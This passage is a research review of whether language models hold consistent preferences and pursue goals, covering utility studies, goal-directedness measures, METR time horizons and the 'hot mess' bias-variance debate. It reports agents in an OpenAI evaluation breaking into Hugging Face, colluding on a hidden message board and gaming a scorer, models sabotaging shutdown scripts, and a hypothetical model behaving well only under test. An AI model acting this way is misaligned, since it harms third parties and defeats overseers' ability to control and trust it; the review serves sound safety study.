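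The choice tests don't test for explicit maximisation, because picking one of two given options doesn't require searching for better ones. For some models, Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict an outcome's fitted utility from the model's internal activity as it processed the outcome's description. The predictions were near chance in the smallest model, but in larger ones they were almost as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to choices. The larger models therefore contain information about how they will rank an outcome, but this doesn't show that they use it to compare possible actions.

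## Do language models act on their preferences and pursue goals?

Language models rank outcomes fairly consistently when researchers ask them to choose between them. The ranking matters much less if it doesn't influence anything else they do. A person might always say that saving the local library matters more than resurfacing a car park, yet do nothing to save it. An agent that maximises expected utility would help the library if it could do so without giving up much, because it uses its ranking to decide what to do.

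### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They used utilities they had already fitted to seven models' choices. Many outcomes were numbers of lives saved, such as 1,000 Buddhists or 60 giraffes, and saving more members of the same group almost always had higher utility.

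Each model then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries for the same task, one to win funding for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

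Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, barely above chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice.

| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt's entry won | 95% interval |
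|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Pleading for effort improved the entries, which counts against one possible defence of the utilities. The defence is that many low-ranked outcomes are still good, so if effort has no downside, a maximiser should write its best entry whether it would save one life or 1,000. The two entries would then be equally good. But the prompts with and without the plea both offered funding for a children's hospital, and a model already doing its best to win that money couldn't have improved its entry.

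The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. The harmful outcomes are some evidence against this, because they made the writing worse even though the sponsor was no more believable. But developers train models not to help with harmful projects, so the models may have been reacting to the harmful wording rather than to the prospect of harm.

More than half of the comparisons ended in ties, and the test could have missed a small effect. But a wider gap in utility between the two outcomes didn't reliably help the preferred side, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman also cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that preferences predicted models' advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. Preferences may therefore influence what a model recommends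 without making it try harder.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferences affect behaviour by offering 20 models pairs of tasks and requiring each model to do the task it picked.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting 20 or 40 words into alphabetical order, and others were more creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This gap had a correlation of 0.83 with capability among the nine models that always reasoned before answering, and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though the second correlation could be due to chance.

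In another experiment, each model picked one question from each of 900 pairs and answered it. Models liked explaining concepts and disliked making ethical judgements and recommending products. They also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. That feature lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. In a third experiment, with tasks from real occupations, models preferred technical and scientific work to real estate, though Wang and colleagues cut off the models' replies soon after they started.

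Nearly every model's favourite questions were from a group that Wang and colleagues call "leisure". They wrote these questions by letting models write about anything they liked, then composing questions that would prompt similar writing. The models' essays were overwhelmingly contemplative, most often about memory and attention. The result may show a writing habit more than a desire for leisure, since these questions prompt what the models tend to write anyway.

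Wang and colleagues also found that cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67 on the questions. Some of the weaker models tended to pick whichever option came first or whichever came second, and this habit can produce cycles. Without the models that had a strong habit of this kind, the correlation was −0.60 for the questions but only −0.25 for the occupational tasks, which is too weak to distinguish from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer to include every model, since choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever causes them. That is a fair description of the choices, but if the improvement comes mainly from models losing the habit of picking by position, we learn little from it about whether their preferences among tasks are becoming more orderly.

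### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Zhuojun Gu, Quan Wang and Shuchu Han compared what models endorse in general with what they choose in particular cases. They wrote 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and several concrete scenarios for each question. If a model endorses a principle in nine wordings out of ten but follows it in only half of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The average deviation was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 per cent of the general questions.

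In one pair of scenarios, GPT-4.1 had to choose a partner. As "Peter", it chose the more attractive candidate, and as "Kate", who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the richer one. When asked to explain Kate's choice, it talked about compatibility and stability and didn't mention that Kate was a woman, although the person's sex was the main thing that had changed. A model's explanation of its choice can therefore leave out the factor that changed it.

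Some of the other deviations aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 endorsed sacrificing one life to save five, and it would swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people. Someone could hold all three views by giving extra weight to harm they cause themselves. The general question behind the Peter and Kate scenarios was what people prioritise in a partner, which is a matter of fact, not the model's own preference. Wang and colleagues add that all the scenarios are hypothetical, so they don't reveal preferences in the usual sense.

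The three studies are compatible. When a model repeatedly faces the same kind of choice, its answers are fairly orderly, and if the choice is between tasks, its answers determine what it does next. But a model's answer to a general question poorly predicts its choices in particular cases, and none of the studies found a model working harder to bring about an outcome it had ranked highly. Models' preferences therefore look more like a collection of dispositions that depend on the situation than a single utility function that guides everything they do.

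### Ability and the use of ability

Models do pursue goals that people give them, though not always with everything they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They object that other measures, including MacDermott's, confuse this with performance. A poor climber who does her utmost to reach the top of a cliff is no less directed at that goal than a good climber who gets there easily. Their formula is

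GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices produce an average height of 15 cm, and the model measures well enough to reach 18 cm. If it builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3, because it gained 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choice. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

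Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could achieve by testing its skills one at a time and simulating how well it would do on a larger task if it used each skill fully. They tested eight models from 2023 to early 2025 on text-based tasks with three to five blocks. Some tasks required measuring, and others required dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Some included random disturbances and irrelevant extracts from Wikipedia.

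Each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, but models could repeat it as often as they liked. If two blocks are 9.5 and 9 cm tall, measuring each once puts them in the wrong order about 35 per cent of the time, and measuring each nine times reduces this to about 13 per cent. All the models took fewer measurements when they needed the heights to build something than when they only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure again, but did not.

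No model was clearly using its full ability on the tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but it still fell short of its full ability. The models ranked similarly across tasks in how fully they used their abilities, and this ranking didn't closely match how well they performed. GPT-4o, for example, was almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than other models when it also had to work out which tower to build.

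Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right approach, so the shortfall wasn't usually due to misunderstanding the task. But knowing when to use a skill is arguably a skill too, so it is hard to separate ability from effort. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring early may be balancing the goal in its prompt against these other aims. The results are therefore evidence that these models don't maximise the assigned goal, but they don't rule out that the models maximise something broader.

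### Inside an agent that is looking for a goal

A model can also fail because it has misread its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model was given a maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests it was responding to the goal rather than familiar layouts.

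When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17 per cent of runs. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, so its apparent preference for keys may just be a pattern from the training data.

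They also trained classifiers to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got roughly 70 per cent of squares right. They usually placed the goal and the model's position near the correct squares, but were imprecise about walls. On average, 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct in the reconstructed maze, so many of its errors may come from an inaccurate internal map rather than weak pursuit of the goal. Some of those moves must fit the reconstructed maze by chance, since two of the four directions can be equally good in an open maze.

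Another decoder, using the model's activity after it had reasoned, predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It is less clear that the model uses the information the decoders found, because altering its internal activity changed its moves only when Arghal and colleagues altered every layer at once. The evidence that it plans is therefore weaker than for the Sokoban network, whose behaviour usually changed when researchers altered its decoded plan. Neither study established that the system was a learned optimiser.

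### How long a task can be

Since then, models have become able to keep going for much longer. METR measures this with the 50 per cent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task, in the time it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on each task, runs the model on it about eight times and fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

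P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 60 minutes and b equal to 1, the model should complete 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also tracks the 80 per cent horizon, which would be 15 minutes in this example.

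| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A correction two months later reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, but the January 2026 figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that can test them.

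A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that would take a person 16 hours, so the horizon doesn't show that anyone can safely leave it to do a two-day job. The model may also finish much sooner than a person would. The tasks come from software and research, and METR warns in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. A model with a long horizon for programming might have a short one for negotiating a lease.

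### What success on long tasks shows

Completing a long task is good evidence that a model can pursue a goal, because so much can go wrong along the way. Suppose a task has 200 steps, the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake makes it fail. It will succeed 13 per cent of the time if it corrects none of its mistakes, and 82 per cent if it notices and corrects nine out of ten. To correct a mistake, the model has to keep track of its goal and find another way to reach it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

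This is goal-directedness in the ordinary sense of steering towards an outcome across varied circumstances, but someone else chose the outcome. A model that repairs a database in one run and trains an image classifier in the next has persistently pursued two goals, and its score doesn't show that it cares about databases or classifiers between runs. It may have no lasting preference about where things end up, like the delivery robot that carries a parcel out on Monday and back on Tuesday.

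A stable goal of the model's own should show up even in unrelated tasks. For example, a model that wanted to spread a political opinion might slip it into both a translation and a spreadsheet, even when that made the work worse. The aversion to tedious work that Wang and colleagues found carries over between several kinds of task, so models have some lasting dispositions. But preferring the shorter of two lists is very different from working towards a particular future, and we can't tell from a model's time horizon whether it has such a goal.

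### Agents outside their authorised scope

Behaviour outside controlled experiments is harder to interpret but may reveal motives that nobody thought to test. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation of cyber skills went beyond their authorised scope and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

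METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same report that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats.

The simplest reading is that the agents were pursuing a high score. This explains why they concentrated on the scorer and kept working after they found a way to cheat. It also fits Højmark's finding that reinforcement learning made o3 more sensitive to what it believed its grader rewarded. A reader of an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggests that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so. On this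 reading, the agents had instrumental reasons for what they did, as Omohundro's chess robot has for resisting being switched off, but their goal needn't have lasted beyond the evaluation.

Alternatively, the agents may have had a goal of their own. The cooperation of hundreds of agents is weak evidence for this, because agents that face the same scorer already have a reason to share what they learn about it. Stronger evidence would be agents making sacrifices that did nothing for their score, such as giving up chances to cheat in order to stay running after the evaluation ended. Nothing in METR's conclusion about motive suggests that the agents did anything like this. The incident is a poor test, though, because an agent with some other long-term goal might also want a high score, for example to make its developer more likely to deploy it.

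Imitation or confusion could also explain part of what happened. The evaluation asked agents to break into software, so some may have thought the attack was part of the exercise. Others may have joined in because the messages they read presented it as normal, just as GPT-OSS-20B fetched keys that opened nothing. If so, the 700 participants did not all decide independently to attack. But the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong reports that at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, so the warning signs were clear enough for some agents to recognise. Imitation also explains the spread of the behaviour better than it explains why work on one obstacle continued for days.

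Pursuit of the score is the best supported of these readings, but different agents may have acted for different reasons. The investigators relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may omit what drove them, as GPT-4.1's explanation of Kate's choice did. METR has since called for deeper investigations of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among the open questions whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour became more common during runs that rewarded passing a scorer, that would support the view that the agents were pursuing the score. If it was equally common before reinforcement learning began, imitation of the training text would be a more likely cause. A goal of the agents' own would have to appear in tasks with quite different scorers or none.

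## Do the errors of more capable models become more consistent?

A model that pursues the wrong goal should make much the same errors on every attempt, rather than the varied errors we would expect from a model that pursues no particular goal. So if capable agents tend to become maximisers, we might expect models' remaining errors to become more consistent as the models improve.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a research scientist at Google Brain, proposed a "hot mess theory", which predicts that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. By coherence he meant roughly how well a single fixed goal explains what an agent does, which is a looser standard than satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory. He observed that people seem to be the most intelligent creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He also argued that pursuing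 only one goal severely constrains a system's behaviour, and that this constraint gets harder to meet as the system becomes more complex.

### The hot mess survey

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with the help of 14 scientists he knew, who had all done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five people then sorted these entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

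When one group ranked an entity as more intelligent, the other group tended to rank it as less coherent. This held for living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and warned that people may see behaviour as incoherent only because they don't understand it. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we can explain less of what a crow does. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* finds his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

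The survey's question about coherence also had three wordings: how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising a single fixed utility function, how well it fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A reader of the critical essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that these are different ideas. The first two wordings favour anything with one simple goal, so a thermostat would count as more coherent than Google. The third is about whether parts of an agent work against each other. A woman may efficiently run a business, raise children and restore old boats although no simple goal explains her life, whereas a man who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution undermines himself although his goal is simple. If the participants were mostly thinking of simple goals, the survey shows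 only that people think cleverer entities have more complicated goals.

Even if the theory is right, more intelligent agents could still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent that applies 30 per cent of 100 units of ability would then be more effective than one that applies 90 per cent of 10 units, because it applies 30 units towards its goal rather than 9.

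### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein was a member of the team. They used a standard result in statistics, which splits the average squared error of repeated attempts into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right answer, and variance is how widely the attempts scatter around their average. If a parcel weighs 10 kg, scales that always show 12 kg have a squared bias of 4 and no variance. Scales that show 8 kg and 12 kg equally often have no bias and a variance of 4. Both have an average squared error of 4, but someone could correct the first set by subtracting 2 kg.

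Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 for the scales that always show 12 kg and 1 for the scales that vary. Because it is a share, it can rise while a model improves in every respect:

| Model | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Strong | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 90% |

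The strong model is more "incoherent" than the weak one, although its attempts vary less and their average is closer to the right answer.

For equally weighted pass-or-fail tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a model which has just failed a test would pass the same test on another attempt. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p. A model that can't do a task at all fails every time and scores 0.

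For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the measure based on probabilities. They asked the leading models how likely each option was to be correct, and measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability the models gave the right one. Bias is the error of an averaged forecast, and variance measures how far individual forecasts stray from that average. A model that answers "50–50" to a two-option question every time has an error-incoherence of 0, even though it is consistently unsure rather than consistently pursuing a wrong answer.

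### Longer reasoning, larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all reasoning models from 2025. The models took MMLU and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. They also repaired software in SWE-bench, where automated tests check each repair, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question in every task. Some safety questions were open-ended and had no single right answer, so for these the researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured only how much the lists varied.

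Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer, across all the tasks and leading models tested. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why error-incoherence rises with reasoning length. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half. The same was true of SWE-bench attempts that took more actions.

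The results for model size were mixed. The researchers compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on MMLU, after grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on hard MMLU questions.

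Error-incoherence rises when bias shrinks faster than variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and each increase in size halves the squared bias but cuts the variance by only a quarter. After three increases, the squared bias and the variance are both about 0.04. Total error has fallen by four-fifths, while error-incoherence has risen from 25 to 53 per cent.

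The pass-or-fail calculation suggests why the trend might depend on difficulty. On a hard question, a small model may fail every time while a larger one sometimes succeeds, so the larger model's failures look more random. On easy questions, a large model may no longer make careless slips, so its remaining errors come mainly from fixed misconceptions and look more consistent. A mistake in the answer key would also make errors look more consistent, because a good model would be marked wrong every time. Hägele and colleagues assume that the keys contain no mistakes.

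### Training a network to imitate an optimiser

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues tested systems whose objective was known exactly. They ran an ordinary optimisation program downhill from 20,000 starting points on a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function that curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the program's next step. The transformers were tiny by current standards, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights. In the test, each transformer took 2,048 steps of its own, starting each one where the last had ended.

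The larger networks followed the correct path for longer and finished nearer the bottom. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

That fits the result on long reasoning, because small errors can accumulate in both cases. But the comparison is loose. The networks always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so they would have followed the same path every time from a given starting point. Their variance came from differences between starting points, whereas in the language model experiments it came from repeated attempts at the same question.

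### Combining attempts

If errors are random, averaging several attempts should cancel many of them. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question. Averaging E answers divided the variance by about E and left the bias unchanged. If the squared bias were 0.10 and the variance 0.30, for example, error-incoherence would fall from 75 per cent for a single answer to 50 per cent for an average of three and 9 per cent for an average of 30.

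A model that acts in the world often can't average the results of repeated attempts. For example, it can draft an email 30 times and compare the drafts, but it can't send the email 30 times and keep the average result. The researchers expect other ways of correcting errors, such as backtracking when a line of reasoning fails, to have an effect similar to averaging.

### Is long reasoning a cause or a symptom?

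One critic of the paper suggested another reason why longer attempts end in more varied answers. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can support several. The variation would then come from how the questions are built, whichever model was answering.

Another possibility is that a model reasons for longer when it is already unsure, and that this uncertainty makes its answers vary. Hägele and colleagues' own results give some support to this. Larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself made models erratic, larger budgets should have raised error-incoherence. There is good evidence that long reasoning correlates with inconsistent errors, but these results give little reason to think that making a model reason for longer makes its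 errors more random.

The correlation still helps someone decide how far to trust a model, because an unusually long chain of reasoning suggests that a second attempt might give a different answer.

### The dispute over what the results mean

The first version of the paper called its measure "incoherence". *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning, since a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. One of the researchers behind the measure agreed that the name had caused confusion and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher added that the team hadn't studied other kinds of coherence, such as whether the errors within a single attempt fit together. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

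Another criticism in the essay is that the paper emphasises its results selectively. According to the essay, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as size increased in most of the comparisons between models of different sizes. For Gemma 3, it fell on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. A member of the team replied that the balance of evidence depends on how much weight each experiment gets, because the survey and the imitation experiment both linked greater ability to less coherence. But the survey recorded opinions, and the imitation experiment used tiny networks. For language models, the fairest summary is in Hägele and colleagues' revised blog post, which describes the relationship as inconsistent.

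The most important disagreement is over what these results imply for much more capable systems. Hägele and colleagues suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted reading French poetry. Their critics don't think the experiments support that conclusion. A model that always picks the same wrong answer in chemistry has a misconception, which doesn't show that it has a goal other than answering correctly. A small share of bias in a model's errors on science questions is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has goals of its own.

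One reader defended the inference by arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, like a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. Frequent random failures would then be some evidence that models aren't becoming very capable while having a wrong goal. This is reasonable, but it depends on testing a model where the wrong goal would affect its behaviour. If a model behaved well in tests so that its developers would deploy it, testers would find only its accidental mistakes, and it would get a high score for error-incoherence. A member of the team answered that such a model's failures would count as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. That is true of its failures after deployment, but the tests would miss those.

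The team apologised for the original blog post, which it had written much more hastily than the paper, and toned down some of the claims. The same member still defended extrapolation, arguing that trends in model error have often held from toy systems up to capable models, and that such measurements predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The argument has some force for total error, which has fallen steadily with scale. It is weaker for error-incoherence, because the effect of model size changes direction with the difficulty of the question. Another weakness is that today's hard questions will be easy for future models, though Hägele and colleagues reply that people will give more capable models harder and longer tasks.

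Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had well-chosen objectives. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink. The agents that spent days trying to get an OpenAI evaluation's scorer to accept their cheats may be an example. The results therefore give no reason to worry less about models that learn to game their rewards, a problem that Hägele and colleagues think deserves relatively more attention.

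### Newer models

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested more recent models in a different way. They argue that even a coherent agent may vary its answers if a question is ambiguous or if it has no preference between the answers. In an earlier experiment, for example, models often sabotaged a script meant to shut them down before they had finished their work. Most of this resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing.

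To avoid such cases, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions on matters with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the replies into groups that no single agent could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of replies in each group. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions. If all 20 replies agree, this is 1, and if they split 15 to 5 it is about 1.75.

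Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 replies were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of questions. The questions were designed to be easy to answer consistently, so this doesn't prove that the models are coherent in general, but it does suggest that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from unclear questions or from indifference. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the raw data from *The Hot Mess of AI* and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. This can happen because a model that makes fewer errors can be more consistent overall, even if its remaining errors are more scattered.

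Models given extra training on a narrow set of examples were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible descriptions of itself when asked who it was. Another, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, sometimes said it was Hitler, but it was equally likely to say that the user was Hitler when asked who the user was. Most of the retrained models did as well at school mathematics as before, although two of the least consistent scored 16 and 20 percentage points lower. This kind of consistency therefore depends on how developers train a model as well as on how capable it is. The researchers tried mixing ordinary examples into the training data only for the models trained on politically slanted economics, and this restored their consistency.

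On practical tasks, consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over two years on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose considerably, but reliability, which includes consistency and robustness to small changes, improved only a little. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. One of their measures scores a model that succeeds at a task with probability p as

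(2p − 1)²

On this measure, a model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time scores 0.64 for consistency, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time scores 0.64. A model that gradually goes from failing at a task to mastering it therefore becomes less consistent before it becomes more consistent. Some of the inconsistency in today's models may reflect how many tasks they succeed at only about half the time.

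### Inconsistent errors and the attractor claim

None of these experiments tests whether a model's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. A program with cyclic preferences over cables may make the same contradictory choices every day, so asking it the same question repeatedly would reveal no inconsistency. An agent with a utility function may still make random errors because it misjudges hard problems. The results therefore neither support nor contradict the finding that larger models choose more consistently between outcomes.

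These results also don't show capable models moving away from maximisation. The strong model in the earlier example has an eighth of the weak model's error, so it is the better maximiser, even though nine-tenths of that error is random. The networks that imitated an optimiser got better at reaching the bottom of the bowl as they grew, even as variance came to make up most of their remaining error. Language models can also complete longer tasks than they used to, which suggests the same trend. But people set the objectives in all these cases, so the improvement isn't evidence that the models have a lasting goal.

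The mix of bias and variance in a capable system's errors affects what happens when it fails. If 1,000 copies of a model make independent mistakes, the damage is scattered and some of the mistakes cancel out, but if the copies share a bias, they all err in the same direction without needing to coordinate. A low share of bias in the total error is reassuring only if the bias is also small enough for the task, because a rare but consistent failure can do more harm than many random ones.
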